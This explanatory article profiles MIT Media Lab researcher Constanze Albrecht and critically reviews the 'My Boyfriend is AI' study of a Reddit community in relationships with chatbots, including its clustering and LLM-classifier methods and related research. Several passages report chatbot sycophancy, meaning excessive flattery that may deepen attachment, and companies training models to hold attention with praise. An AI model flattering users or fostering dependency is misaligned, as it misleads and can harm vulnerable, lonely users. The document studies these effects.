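# Constanze Albrecht: MIT Media Lab researcher on human–AI relationships

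## Who is Constanze Albrecht, and how did she come to study people's relationships with AI?

Constanze Albrecht is a graduate student in the Cyborg Psychology group at the MIT Media Lab, an interdisciplinary laboratory. The group studies how people and AI systems affect one another. She trained in psychology, engineering and neuroscience, and most of her earlier research was about brains. Her public profile comes from *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people in relationships with chatbots. She is the second of its six authors. She explained the findings in Rhiannon Williams's article for MIT Technology Review, *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot*, and discussed them again in May 2026 on the journalist Laurie Segall's podcast, *Mostly Human*.

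To follow her remarks, readers need to distinguish companion apps from general-purpose chatbots. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer personal or role-play conversation, and customers come to them for some sort of relationship. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, help with all kinds of tasks. Either can become an AI companion, meaning a chatbot that a person treats as a friend or partner, whatever its maker intended. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that Replika had over 30 million registered users by August 2024 and Character.AI had 20 million by March of that year. But Williams reported that members of the Reddit community were more likely to have a general-purpose chatbot as a partner than a companion app.

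The line between the two depends on what a company sells, and it doesn't match how people use the products very well. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT interaction logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. Other researchers have since studied general-purpose chatbots in their own right. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) combined 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. Participants' ideas of their companions drew on both their beliefs about the chatbot's own agency and how much autonomy they thought the platform allowed it.

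### Training and early research

Nearly everything public about Albrecht's education comes from two short biographies, both titled *Constanze Albrecht*, one from the MIT Media Lab and one from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies. She took two bachelor's degrees in Munich, one in engineering science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and one in psychology at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU). She then took a master's degree in neuroinformatics in the joint programme of ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich. Neuroinformatics uses computation to analyse recordings from the nervous system and to model how it works. Both biographies list the same degrees, but they share whole sentences and probably come from one draft, so they are probably not independent evidence.

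Her early projects ranged from behaviour to single cells. At LMU she explored how brain stimulation affects visual search, the task of finding a target among distracting objects. With the neuroscientist Ali Ertürk she studied changes in the blood vessels inside the skull as a way of predicting strokes. This work won a best poster award at what both biographies call the "Cambridge Symposium". At ETH Zurich's Neurotechnology Lab she labelled single neurons to map the circuitry of the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes take in. Labelling cells one at a time lets a researcher trace each cell's branches, which would otherwise be hidden among those of thousands of neighbouring cells.

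The available evidence doesn't establish what Albrecht researched at Neuralink, the brain-implant company that Elon Musk co-founded. Only her MIT Media Lab biography mentions an internship there, and the wording is ambiguous: "a research internship at Neuralink, investigating intracranial vasculature changes for stroke prediction", followed by Ertürk's name. The stroke project could be the subject of the internship or a separate item in a list. The second reading is more likely, because the Foresight Institute biography describes the stroke project with Ertürk in the same words and doesn't mention Neuralink. On that reading, the MIT biography gives no subject for the internship.

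### Two groups at the Media Lab

Albrecht's first known work at MIT was in Fluid Interfaces, Pattie Maes's research group. Maes is a professor of media technology who has researched AI and human–computer interaction for more than thirty years. Her group designs AI systems to support decision-making, learning, health and wellbeing, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Advancing Humans with AI (AHA)*.

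Both biographies list two projects Albrecht worked on there. One was reconstructing three-dimensional objects from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Broadly, a researcher records the signal while a person looks at an object, then trains a model to recover the object's shape from the signal alone. This is difficult because the skull blurs together the activity of millions of neurons before it reaches an electrode. The other project combined several kinds of bodily measurement to detect when a person is reasoning or in conflict. It is unclear from the biographies whether "conflict" means a quarrel between people or competing responses within one person, and neither biography includes results for either project.

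She is now in the Cyborg Psychology group, whose founding director, Pat Pataranutaporn, was first author on the companionship study. He took his doctorate in Fluid Interfaces and stayed as a postdoctoral researcher. His best-known project, *Future You*, lets people talk with an AI simulation of their older selves. On its *Cyborg Psychology* page at the MIT Media Lab, the group divides its field into "mind shaped by machine, mind made in machine, and minds merged with machine". The companionship study fits the first category, and Albrecht's work with brain signals is closer to the third.

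Three of the remaining authors are graduate students: Sheer Karny and Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok in Cyborg Psychology, and Auren Liu in the Harvard–MIT programme in Health Sciences and Technology. Maes is the last author.

Maes and Pataranutaporn also lead Advancing Humans with AI (AHA), a research programme that involves several MIT Media Lab groups and opened with a symposium on 10 April 2025. Its premise is that developers spend heavily on making AI more capable and far less on finding out how people respond to it. According to the Media Lab's announcement, the programme's founders worry about harms including overreliance, manipulation, loss of agency and "unhealthy human-AI relationships". Albrecht is listed on one of AHA's projects, *AI and Human Psychology*, along with Maes, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Archiwaranguprok.

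Neither biography contains a date, and no public record gives the years of her degrees, her arrival at MIT or her move from one group to the other. Pataranutaporn became an assistant professor on 1 September 2025, and the MIT Media Lab's announcement of his appointment described a research group as something he still aimed to build. Albrecht can therefore hardly have joined Cyborg Psychology in its present form before that autumn, and by the May 2026 podcast she was describing herself as part of it. The Reddit data, however, run only to August 2025, so the study must have been under way before Pataranutaporn had his own faculty group, when he and Maes were both in Fluid Interfaces. That suggests she came to the subject through people she already worked with, though no source describes how she joined the project.

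### Brains and AI

Albrecht's two biographies focus on the intersection of neuroscience and AI, though they stress different parts of it. Neither mentions AI companions, even though her press appearances have been about chatbots and loneliness.

According to her Foresight Institute biography, Albrecht currently researches "Neuro-AI", which uses methods for studying artificial neural networks to learn about the human brain. The biography mentions mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes by examining its internal numbers, along with two narrower techniques.

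Sparse feature decomposition starts from a practical difficulty. At any moment the activity in one layer of a network is a long list of numbers, x, and a single concept may be spread over many of them. The method looks for a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₘ such that

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where nearly all of the coefficients f are zero for any given input. A common way to find the dictionary is to train a second, small network to minimise the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(|f₁| + … + |fₘ|), that grows with the size of the coefficients. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and a rougher reconstruction. If the method works, each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a face or a negation. A neuroscientist can then ask whether activity in some region of the brain rises and falls with that feature.

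Representation analysis studies how a system organises the things it processes, and researchers can use it to compare a model with a brain. Because a neuron in the cortex has no counterpart in the network, one standard solution is to show both the same set of pictures, perhaps 100, and measure how different the responses are for every pair. The researcher then correlates the resulting 100-by-100 table for the brain with the one for the model. A high correlation means that pictures that produce similar responses in the brain also tend to produce similar responses in the model. The two may still use different computations, which is one of the main reasons for caution about using networks as models of the brain.

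The MIT Media Lab biography focuses more on applications. It describes "neural recommendation systems", which would combine brain activity, the context of a person's behaviour and the internal representations of an AI model to infer what the person intends. An ordinary recommender learns from clicks, purchases and viewing time. A neural one would also use brain activity, and might detect interest or confusion before the user had done anything. The biography suggests that this closer integration could support human agency and wellbeing. It could also undermine them, since a system that infers intentions earlier has more opportunity to steer them. Manipulation and loss of agency are both among the AHA programme's listed concerns.

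There is little published work to check these interests against, and what is available covers different subjects. The MIT Media Lab's list of her publications has one entry, the companionship study, which uses no brain data. The list is incomplete, since it omits the policy papers described below, and it would not include any unfinished graduate work.

*Neural Transparency* (2026), by Albrecht's MIT Media Lab colleagues Karny, Anthony Baez and Pataranutaporn, describes interfaces that use interpretability to help people anticipate how a personalised model will behave. On the podcast, Pataranutaporn said the aim was to estimate, before anyone uses a model, how often it will be toxic or sycophantic (agreeing with and praising its user more than is warranted). Albrecht is not an author of the paper, but she lists interpretability among her interests, and the paper shows how it can help people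 predict the behaviour of a chatbot partner.

### Policy work

Both biographies also credit Albrecht with policy work on how to develop AI and neurotechnology responsibly. They describe it as "featured by" Stanford Law School, the European Commission and UNESCO. Documents exist for the first two.

The Stanford one is a journal article dated 5 December 2024, and Albrecht is the fifth of its six authors. *How Quantum Technologies May Be Integrated Into Healthcare, What Regulators Should Consider* (Kop, Slijpen and colleagues, 2024) discusses the use of AI and quantum technology in precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient. Quantum technology here means devices that use effects such as superposition and entanglement to do things classical devices cannot. The applications described include treatment plans that adjust to real-time monitoring, faster drug design and the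 stimulation of individual neurons, which is so far only theoretical. The article lists no affiliation for Albrecht, but the name, publisher and subject all match her biographies, so the identification is fairly safe.

A day later, Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center published a shorter version by the same six people, *A Brief Quantum Medicine Policy Guide* (2024). It recommends regulation before, during and after a technology's introduction, as well as international standards and guidelines that adapt as the technology changes. It also offers ten principles for healthcare policymakers.

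The link to the European Commission is looser than "featured by" might suggest. *Regulating Quantum & AI in Healthcare* (2024) presents the same work in a community content area of Futurium, a Commission website. Hosting there is not an endorsement and does not show that Commission officials used the work. The UNESCO claim rests only on the two biographies, neither of which names a document. None of this policy writing is about companionship, but it does show that she was thinking about AI regulation at least nine months before the Reddit study appeared.

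### Her own account

Albrecht gave her reasons on the podcast, and StationLM's *My AI Boyfriend* (2026) transcribes the episode. The machine-made transcript gives her name only as "Constance", but it describes her as a graduate student in Pataranutaporn's group and a co-author of the study, so the speaker is almost certainly Albrecht.

When Segall asked why the subject was personal to her, Albrecht said she had studied both psychology and engineering as an undergraduate and had always looked for the place where they meet. She said this was hard to find before AI became part of everyday life. She tried other routes, including combining biology with engineering, and now sees for the first time how closely psychology and engineering are connected. Her degrees and early projects are consistent with this account, as far as they go. Stimulating the brain to see how visual search changes, for example,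 uses engineering tools to study psychology. But she gave the account in hindsight, in response to a personal question, and it explains her attraction to the field better than it explains why she worked on this particular study.

Her other reasons concerned the scale of AI's effects. She said AI is changing how people deal with one another, and gave the example of whether she talks to a friend or asks ChatGPT for advice. She thinks that society underestimates this change and that regulators do not yet know how to handle systems so personalised that they change from day to day. She expects the new field to proceed by trial and error, and left open whether researchers' existing measures will work for it.

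## How was the "My Boyfriend is AI" study done, and what did it find?

Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied what members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had already chosen to write, without interviewing or surveying anyone. The subreddit had more than 27,000 members at the time. Albrecht is the fourth of the paper's six authors, though she can appear to be second because the PDF lists the names in columns.

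### From posts to themes

The team used Reddit's official interface to download 1,506 of the community's top-ranked posts, dating from December 2024, when the community began, to August 2025. Reddit ranks posts by votes, so the sample leans towards posts that members liked. The complete record was not available through the interface, although other researchers have obtained full histories of similar communities from third-party archives.

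The researchers joined each post's title to its text and ran the result through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (768 of them here). Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so an algorithm can group the posts without any topics to start from. To choose the number of groups, K, the team calculated the following for every K from 3 to 20:

W(K) = the sum, over all posts, of ‖x − μ‖²,

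where x is a post's list of numbers and μ is the centre of its group. More groups nearly always make W smaller, so the lowest value is no guide. The usual solution is to look for the "elbow", the point after which an extra group stops helping much. The elbow came at six. This is a rule of thumb, and a different K would have given broader or narrower themes from the same posts.

Claude Sonnet 4 then used sample posts from each group to generate a title, a summary and a few keywords, which human researchers checked. The post counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

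| Theme | Share | Posts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple photos and other images | 19.85% | 299 | AI-generated portraits, anniversary pictures |
| ChatGPT-specific discussion | 18.33% | 276 | Instructions for keeping a companion's personality stable |
| Dating and romance | 17.00% | 256 | Falling in love, engagements, telling the family |
| Coping with model updates and loss | 16.73% | 252 | Grief, comparisons of old and new models |
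| Partner introductions | 16.47% | 248 | First posts by people who had been reading for a while |
| Community support | 11.62% | 175 | Relief at finding others, replies to critics |

### The classifiers and how far to trust them

Grouping posts showed what people talked about, but not how many reported feeling less lonely. To count such reports, the team wrote 19 LLM classifiers, each a set of instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 to sort posts into fixed categories. Some classifiers, such as the one for relationship stage, allowed only one answer per post, while others, such as those for benefits and harms, allowed several.

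To see how much the labels depended on the model, the researchers repeated the task with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. For the single-answer classifiers, the average Spearman correlation between the two models was 0.516. Spearman's coefficient compares rankings: 1 means that both models put the posts in the same order, and 0 means that there is no tendency for the two orders to rise or fall together. (It suits an ordered scale, such as level of risk, better than unordered categories such as type of post.)

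For the multiple-answer classifiers the team used Jaccard similarity,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of labels that both models chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Suppose Claude labels a post with reduced loneliness, constant availability and a safe space, and GPT-5-nano chooses the first two plus better self-understanding. The models share two labels out of four, so J is 0.5. The study's average was 0.506, though an average like that can also come from a mixture of perfect matches and complete misses.

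"My Boyfriend is AI" describes this as moderate agreement, which seems fair. A different model would have labelled many individual posts differently. The totals might still be similar if the disagreements cancel out, but that isn't guaranteed. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, for example by misreading the same joke. However, GPT-5-nano is probably the less accurate of the two, and some of the disagreement presumably comes from its errors.

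Classifier errors distort the figures for rare categories most. If a classifier wrongly detected suicidal thoughts in one of every hundred posts that contain none, it would produce about 15 false positives across the 1,506 posts. That is more than half of the roughly 26 posts behind the paper's figure of 1.7%. The same error rate would barely affect the figure for a category that covers a third of the posts. So it's reasonable to trust a gap like 36.7% against 2.6%, and to treat 4.6% and 4.3% as equal.

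### Platforms, benefits and harms

ChatGPT or another OpenAI product was the companion's platform in 36.7% of posts, compared with 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude, 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. A post could have more than one platform label, and OpenAI products account for about 68% of the 810 labels in the chart behind these figures. No plausible classifier error would reverse OpenAI's lead. The figures don't show that companion apps are unpopular, because, as the authors point out, Replika users have their own subreddit.

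Romantic companionship was the most common need members described, in 23.3% of posts. Entertainment came next at 15.1%, and sexual or intimate connection appeared in only 3.2%.

The most common benefits were reduced loneliness (12.2%) and support at any hour (11.9%), followed by a safe place to express feelings (9.9%) and better mental health (6.2%). In 4.2% of posts, members credited a companion with getting them through a crisis. One person with borderline personality disorder wrote that conversations with a companion were restful in a way that conversations with people were not, and left more energy for human friends.

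Emotional dependency or addiction was the most common harm, at 9.5%, followed by dissociation from reality or confusion about it at 4.6% and avoidance of real relationships at 4.3%. The same person can experience both harms and benefits. One member panicked at the thought of losing a companion, accepted that this might be dependency, and didn't care.

The paper also contains an "objective risk assessment", which puts 26.8% of posts at low risk with healthy boundaries and 1.9% at medium-high risk. Calling it objective is an overstatement, because each rating is a language model's judgement of a person's safety from a single post.

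### What the percentages are percentages of

Most of the paper's figures are shares of all 1,506 posts, including the many in which the subject never came up. The question of how relationships begin shows why this matters. Members explained the beginning in only 16.7% of posts, or about 252. In 10.2% of all posts (about 154) the relationship had begun by what the study calls an unintentional pathway, while the person was using AI for something else. In 6.5% (about 98) the person had gone looking for a companion. Among the posts with an answer, that gives

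10.2 / 16.7 ≈ 61% unintentional, and 6.5 / 16.7 ≈ 39% deliberate.

Both sets of figures are correct, but it is wrong to say that "only 6.5% of members sought out a companion", because for 83.3% of the posts it is unknown whether the poster sought one out.

Readers can also overstate the role of productivity, partly because the paper's overview attributes the whole 10.2% to "productivity-focused interactions". In the detailed results, productivity accounts for 6.6% of posts, with entertainment (1.8%) and curiosity (1.5%) making up most of the rest. The productivity figure represents about 99 posts, almost the same number as for a deliberate search. The stories also call for caution, because members introducing a partner often stressed that they had never wanted one, and the authors interpret this as partly a way for members to present themselves as rational people who happened to fall in love.

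Claude also judged the effect on people's lives in only 30.7% of posts, or about 462. It found a clear net benefit in 25.4% of all posts, net harm in 3.0% and a mixed effect in 2.4%. As shares of the posts it judged, these are roughly 83%, 10% and 8%. The ratio of benefit to harm is more than eight to one either way. The 3.0% is a share of posts, so the study did not find that 3% of users suffer harm.

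The results for human relationships are much less favourable than the eight-to-one ratio. Only 9.1% of posts, around 137, addressed the question. Of those, about 34% reported improvement, 22% damage and 44% a neutral or mixed effect, though these figures are rough because the sample is small.

Three more readings go wrong in a similar way:

- **"72% of users are single."** The overview puts it like this, but the 72.1% covers posts by people who were single *or who mentioned no partner*. A married person who posted a picture of a companion and nothing else would fall into this group.
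- **"71% experienced no harm."** Members mentioned no harm in 71.0% of posts. Many posts are pictures, introductions or technical advice, where harm would be an odd thing to bring up.
- **"Most users have been with their companion for over six months."** The figure is 29.9% of all posts. It is a majority only among the 44% or so where Claude could identify a stage of the relationship.

Finally, the percentages are shares of posts, so they don't estimate how many members, let alone how many chatbot users, have had a given experience. One member may have written ten of the 1,506 posts, and most of the 27,000 members can't have written any.

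### Grief after model updates

A model update, in which a company changes the model behind a chatbot, can alter how a companion talks overnight. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, near the end of the study period, and temporarily withdrew GPT-4o, the older model that many members' companions ran on.

The reactions read like accounts of a death or a breakup. One member said a week without GPT-4o felt like having their heart torn out, and called the day it came back one of the best of their life. Another applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to the old model. A third reported that GPT-5 had told them it was not the same being as their companion and would not pretend to be. Members also complained of changed voices, stricter limits on intimacy, and personalities that drifted even when the version stayed the same.

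Members also tried to preserve their companions. Some saved conversations as files, or had the companion describe its own style and pasted the description into ChatGPT's custom instructions. Others kept small daily rituals, which at least one member credited with preserving a companion through the move to GPT-5.

The largest group within this theme, on rupture and bereavement, makes up 27% of the posts about updates and loss, or about 4.5% of all posts. The paper gives the figure as 26.98% "of all discussions", but that label can't be right. The shares inside the photo theme, for instance, add up to exactly 100%, so they must be shares of a theme.

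Timing probably raised even the theme's overall share, since data collection ended in the month of the release and members vote for what is on their minds. For a rough comparison, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), from the same laboratory, drew 500 posts at random from five companion communities for *"Death" of a Chatbot*. Two people read every post, agreed on 97.2% of them, and found that 10% concerned losing or ending a companion. That share was lower than the Reddit theme's, even though the definition was broader and included people who had deleted an app themselves.

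People grieved AI companions in this way before GPT-5. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recount that Replika users called their companions "lobotomized" after the app removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and that Soulmate users held digital funerals when that app closed later that year. In their closer reading of posts about loss, grief tended to be most intense when people treated the companion as most human. People who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. These are patterns in what people wrote, so they don't show whether seeing a chatbot as human causes the grief or whether both come from a deeper attachment.

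*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) returned to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI when it had over 75,000 members. It is apparently the conference version of *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, since the data match. The researchers collected new posts as well as top-ranked ones, which reduces the bias towards popular material, and added interviews and a survey. Participants found companies' changes, such as retired models and new restrictions, more disruptive than anything from their social circles or public opinion. However, the backlash against GPT-5 had prompted the study, and the team recruited people in the months just after it, when the subject was still fresh.

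### The study's limits and its publication status

Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. Their sample consists of popular posts from one community, so it may overrepresent striking experiences and miss dull or ambivalent ones. People who had a bad time and left are unlikely to appear in it, and the community openly welcomes positive accounts. Members are pseudonymous, so the team had no demographic information.

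The community's rules also affect what the study could find. For example, moderators ban discussion of whether AI is conscious because they say it derails conversation, so the study can't show how many members believe their companion has feelings. Lee and colleagues ran into the same concern and removed questions about how human a companion seems from the survey they shared in the community.

The study makes no causal claims, because a person who feels better after meeting a chatbot may also have changed jobs or started therapy. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) supports this caution with an analysis of social media data, which found that people expressed more grief and focused more on relationships, but also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Members who say a companion reduced their loneliness may well be right about themselves, but their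 accounts can't establish the average effect.

The paper is still a preprint. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that it was under peer review, and the manuscript's template names CHI 2026, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. The template has a placeholder for the publication's identifier, so it indicates only where the authors hoped to publish. Co-author Sheer Karny's biography on his MIT Media Lab page describes the paper as a "pre-print", and the laboratory's page for the paper lists no journal or conference. No peer-reviewed version is on record, so there are no revised figures to replace the originals.

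### How other Reddit communities compare

Two studies from 2026 cover more communities, and both found that people there spend much of their time discussing the technology. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) searched for terms such as "soulmate" and "my AI" and analysed 5,504 posts from eight communities. Only 45% were about the user's own relationship with a bot. Since the search terms favoured such posts, the share among all posts is probably lower.

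Three language models from different companies coded each post, and the majority determined the final code. The models' agreement with one another was again moderate: all three agreed on whether a post concerned the user's own relationship in 59.8% of cases. Fabes also hand-coded 125 posts, a sample weighted toward difficult ones, and agreed with the models on about 87% of the codes. This is a better check than the MIT team's comparison of two models because it includes a human reader.

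The 45% doesn't contradict the earlier study, because only 424 of the posts came from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and a small neighbouring community. Most of the others came from product forums, where people naturally ask for technical help.

Emotional tone also differs. In posts about their own bots, users expressed positive emotion in 33%, negative in 18% and a mixture in 16%, so positive posts outnumbered negative ones by less than two to one. The emotion in a post doesn't measure a companion's net effect on the user's life, since someone can write sadly about a companion that has helped them. Still, the contrast with eight to one suggests that the MIT figure owes a good deal to the community being supportive and the sample being drawn from its favourite posts.

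Fabes found the highest share of negative emotion, about 25%, in posts about memory, personality changes and moving between platforms, which fits the findings on model updates. Of the posts mainly about the relationship, under 8% focused on sexual role-play. The MIT study's figure for sexual needs was also low, but forum rules and embarrassment could have lowered both figures.

In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) filtered 1.38 million posts down to 3,292 in which people disclosed their own romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. The posts date from 2017 to 2025, and 93.6% came from five communities for Replika and Character.AI. Technical issues were the largest category at 31%, followed by platform rules at 26%. Openly positive accounts of intimacy made up 6%.

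That 6% is also easy to misread, because each post has only one topic. Chang and colleagues quote a user who calls a Replika character "my wife", says she has their heart, and asks how to make her more lifelike, and that post counts as a technical issue. Affection must therefore appear in far more than 6% of the posts, even if it's seldom the main subject.

The change over time is harder to dismiss. Each year, the odds that a post was mainly about positive intimacy fell by about 30%, while the odds that it was about platform rules rose by about 36%. The mix of communities also changed over this period, which may account for some of the shift. But users were complaining that updates had made their partners colder or more forgetful well before OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and on apps sold for companionship.

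## What does Albrecht say about why people bond with chatbots, and does the evidence agree?

Albrecht's two known public statements, in Williams's article and on Segall's podcast, together give a rough explanation of why people bond with chatbots. People start using a chatbot for another purpose, it responds personally and supportively at any hour, and it meets a need for connection that has gone unmet since the pandemic. She adds that many users report better mental health.

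StationLM's transcript has no speaker labels, and Pataranutaporn answered many of the same questions, so only remarks that follow Segall's use of Albrecht's first name are fairly safe to attribute to Albrecht. In its list of quotations, StationLM credits Albrecht with a line about everyday encounters between humans and algorithms, but that line is Segall reading from the paper's conclusion.

### Do people set out to form these bonds?

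Albrecht told Williams that people "don't set out to have emotional relationships with these chatbots". She argued that the systems are emotionally intelligent enough to trick people who only wanted information, and that "it could happen to all of us" who use them normally. On the podcast, she said users never look for anything specific. Her study doesn't support "never", since about 39% of the posts that explained how a relationship began described a deliberate search.

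The claim that these bonds are "often unplanned" is easier to defend. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to making a friend at work. Someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague involved, gets a sympathetic answer, and says a little more next time. The paper also cites a nationally representative US survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. But the paper isn't independent confirmation, because it cites the Reddit study as evidence and Pattie Maes is an author of both.

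Better support comes from a separate team's survey of 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 46.8% of the rest still described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Some of these descriptions are probably role-play, where calling a character a boyfriend is part of the story, and Character.AI is a companion app rather than a neutral work tool. Still, a person's stated reason for using a chatbot is evidently a poor guide to how the relationship develops.

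Shi and colleagues also review an experiment, run in collaboration with OpenAI, that comes closer to testing the process itself. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, they said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Preference for AI | Preference for humans |
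|---|---|---|
| Personal | up 11.6% | down 10.3% |
| Open-ended | up 9.5% | down 5.4% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

The open-ended group fits Albrecht's account fairly well, since nobody told them to confide in the chatbot. The non-personal group fits it less well, because they most resembled the people she describes as "just out to get information", and a month of daily use barely changed their preferences. However, they had been told to avoid personal topics, so they had less chance to drift into them than ordinary users. Wanting to talk to an AI about a problem is also much weaker than loving one.

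### Could it happen to anyone?

A forum for people with AI partners can't answer this. The Reddit posts indicate how many attached people began with ordinary use, whereas Albrecht's claim is about how many ordinary users become attached. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(bond | ordinary start) = P(ordinary start | bond) × P(bond) / P(ordinary start).

Most bonds with chatbots could begin by accident even if few ordinary users form one. The host of a podcast from Northwestern University's Ryan Institute said that 4% of American adults use AI for companionship, friendship or romance. Suppose that 61% of them started by accident, the share among Reddit posts that said how the relationship began, and that half of all adults began using chatbots for ordinary purposes. Then about 5% of the people who began for ordinary purposes (0.61 × 0.04 / 0.5) would have formed a bond. This figure is only an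 illustration, because the 61% comes from an unrepresentative forum and the one-half is invented.

It's also unclear whether everyone is equally susceptible. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, six of the 13 people interviewed cited past trauma as a reason a relationship with AI worked for them. Eight said, without being asked, that they were neurodivergent (autistic or with ADHD) and described this as a key reason. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't establish a rate, but those proportions are high enough to make the claim about "all of us" doubtful.

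On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues could not predict well who uses chatbots mainly for companionship. Social network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation. People with smaller networks were somewhat more likely to name companionship, but single people were slightly less likely. So there may be no obvious type of person who uses chatbots this way, at least among people who have already chosen Character.AI.

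In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed 303 companion users and then followed 110 people as they used a generic chatbot. By the third week, participants saw the new chatbot much as they saw the companion they already had. This is good evidence that a chatbot doesn't need special branding to become a companion. But it is weak evidence about people who have never had one, because these participants had already shown they could form such a bond.

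Albrecht's word "trick" seems wrong for many of the people in her own study. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote a member of the Reddit community who regularly asks a companion about the code and probabilities behind its answers, and who says this strengthened their feelings. Their classifier labelled only 1.3% of posts as treating the AI as fully human, though 42.2% showed a strong suspension of disbelief. Knowing that a partner is an AI does seem to matter when people first meet. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI outperformed humans only when it was labelled "human". Members of the Reddit community knew from the first message that they were talking to an AI, so something other than deception must have kept them there.

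### Personalisation, availability and unconditional support

On the podcast, Albrecht attributed the bonds mainly to personalisation. She said members feel unconditionally supported, can talk to the chatbot whenever they want and don't feel judged. She also mentioned sycophancy, describing the models as too nice in many ways.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 15.1% of members' posts discussed customisation and personality features and 13.1% discussed memory or continuity, compared with 5.0% for the benefit of not being judged. But the features members discuss aren't necessarily what made them attached. Someone who already loves a companion has reason to ask how to keep its personality stable. Users also do some of the personalising themselves. One member advises others to tell a companion when it sounds like a "default bot" and to praise the replies that feel right, until "it becomes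 yours". This effort could be a cause of the bond, a result of it, or both.

In the 28-day experiment, everyone used the same model for five minutes a day, and the groups differed only in what they talked about. Availability alone therefore can't explain why the personal group changed and the non-personal group didn't. The experiment didn't vary how personalised or flattering the chatbot was, so it can't separate the effects of personalisation and flattery.

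The closest thing to a test of whether sycophancy helps people bond with chatbots came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* cites OpenAI's own description of GPT-4o as "overly flattering or agreeable" and suggests that this may have deepened people's connections to it. Members who lost GPT-4o found GPT-5 cold, as one would expect if flattery had been part of the attraction. However, the update changed many things at once, including familiar habits of speech, which people may have missed whether or not they were flattering.

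Constant support can also lose its appeal. One member in the Reddit study still loved their companion but had begun to predict its replies and now found its sweet words hollow. If this is common, sycophancy could help a bond form and then weaken it. The study can't show how common it is, partly because people who get bored probably stop posting.

Pataranutaporn's explanation on the podcast focused more on companies, which need to keep subscribers and can train a model to hold their attention with praise and pet names. Albrecht's focused more on what users were missing. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies, since a company can change how it trains a model but can't do much about users' lack of friends.

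### Did isolation after COVID prepare the ground?

Albrecht said that since COVID most people have found it hard to form the same bonds with other humans, and that AI arrived at the right moment to replace the deep conversations they wanted. She offered no data for this. Pataranutaporn suggested something similar, also without data, and added that people had got used to relationships by text and video call.

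Their study can't test the idea, since its posts begin only in December 2024. The paper cites the US Surgeon General's warning of a "loneliness epidemic" and a figure of one-third for loneliness in industrialised countries, but neither shows whether the pandemic made loneliness more common. The timing is also weak evidence, because fluent general-purpose chatbots became widely available within three years of the first lockdowns. AI relationships would have increased after the pandemic even if isolation had played no part. Some people were also in love with Replika characters before COVID, according to posts that Chang and colleagues collected, which go back to 2017.

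Some evidence supports a more modest version of the claim, that lonely people turn to chatbots. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* reports on research that followed people over time. The researchers concluded that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. They called the analysis exploratory. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less socially connected four months later but didn't use chatbots more, which complicates the conclusion.

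Segall also read Albrecht a post by a member who has a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job, isn't lonely, and loves an AI anyway. Albrecht replied that it is very difficult to say what particular people are looking for, and that the chatbot may fill a gap they couldn't have described. That may be true, but it makes the isolation theory hard to disprove, because posts by people who say they're lonely would support it and any post by someone who says they aren't could be explained by a gap they can't describe.

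### Do companions improve mental health?

Albrecht was careful to say that users *report* improvements, which they do. She, or possibly a colleague, also mentioned the *Future You* project, in which talking to a simulated older self reduced anxiety. That exercise has a specific purpose, and it can't show what months with an AI partner would do.

The main evidence on the other side is the study by Zhang and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Besides the survey, 237 participants donated 4,664 chat sessions. The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than other users (95%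 confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), after adjusting for intensity of use, age, gender and relationship status. The gap remained, but was smaller, when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions of their chatbot or from the chats.

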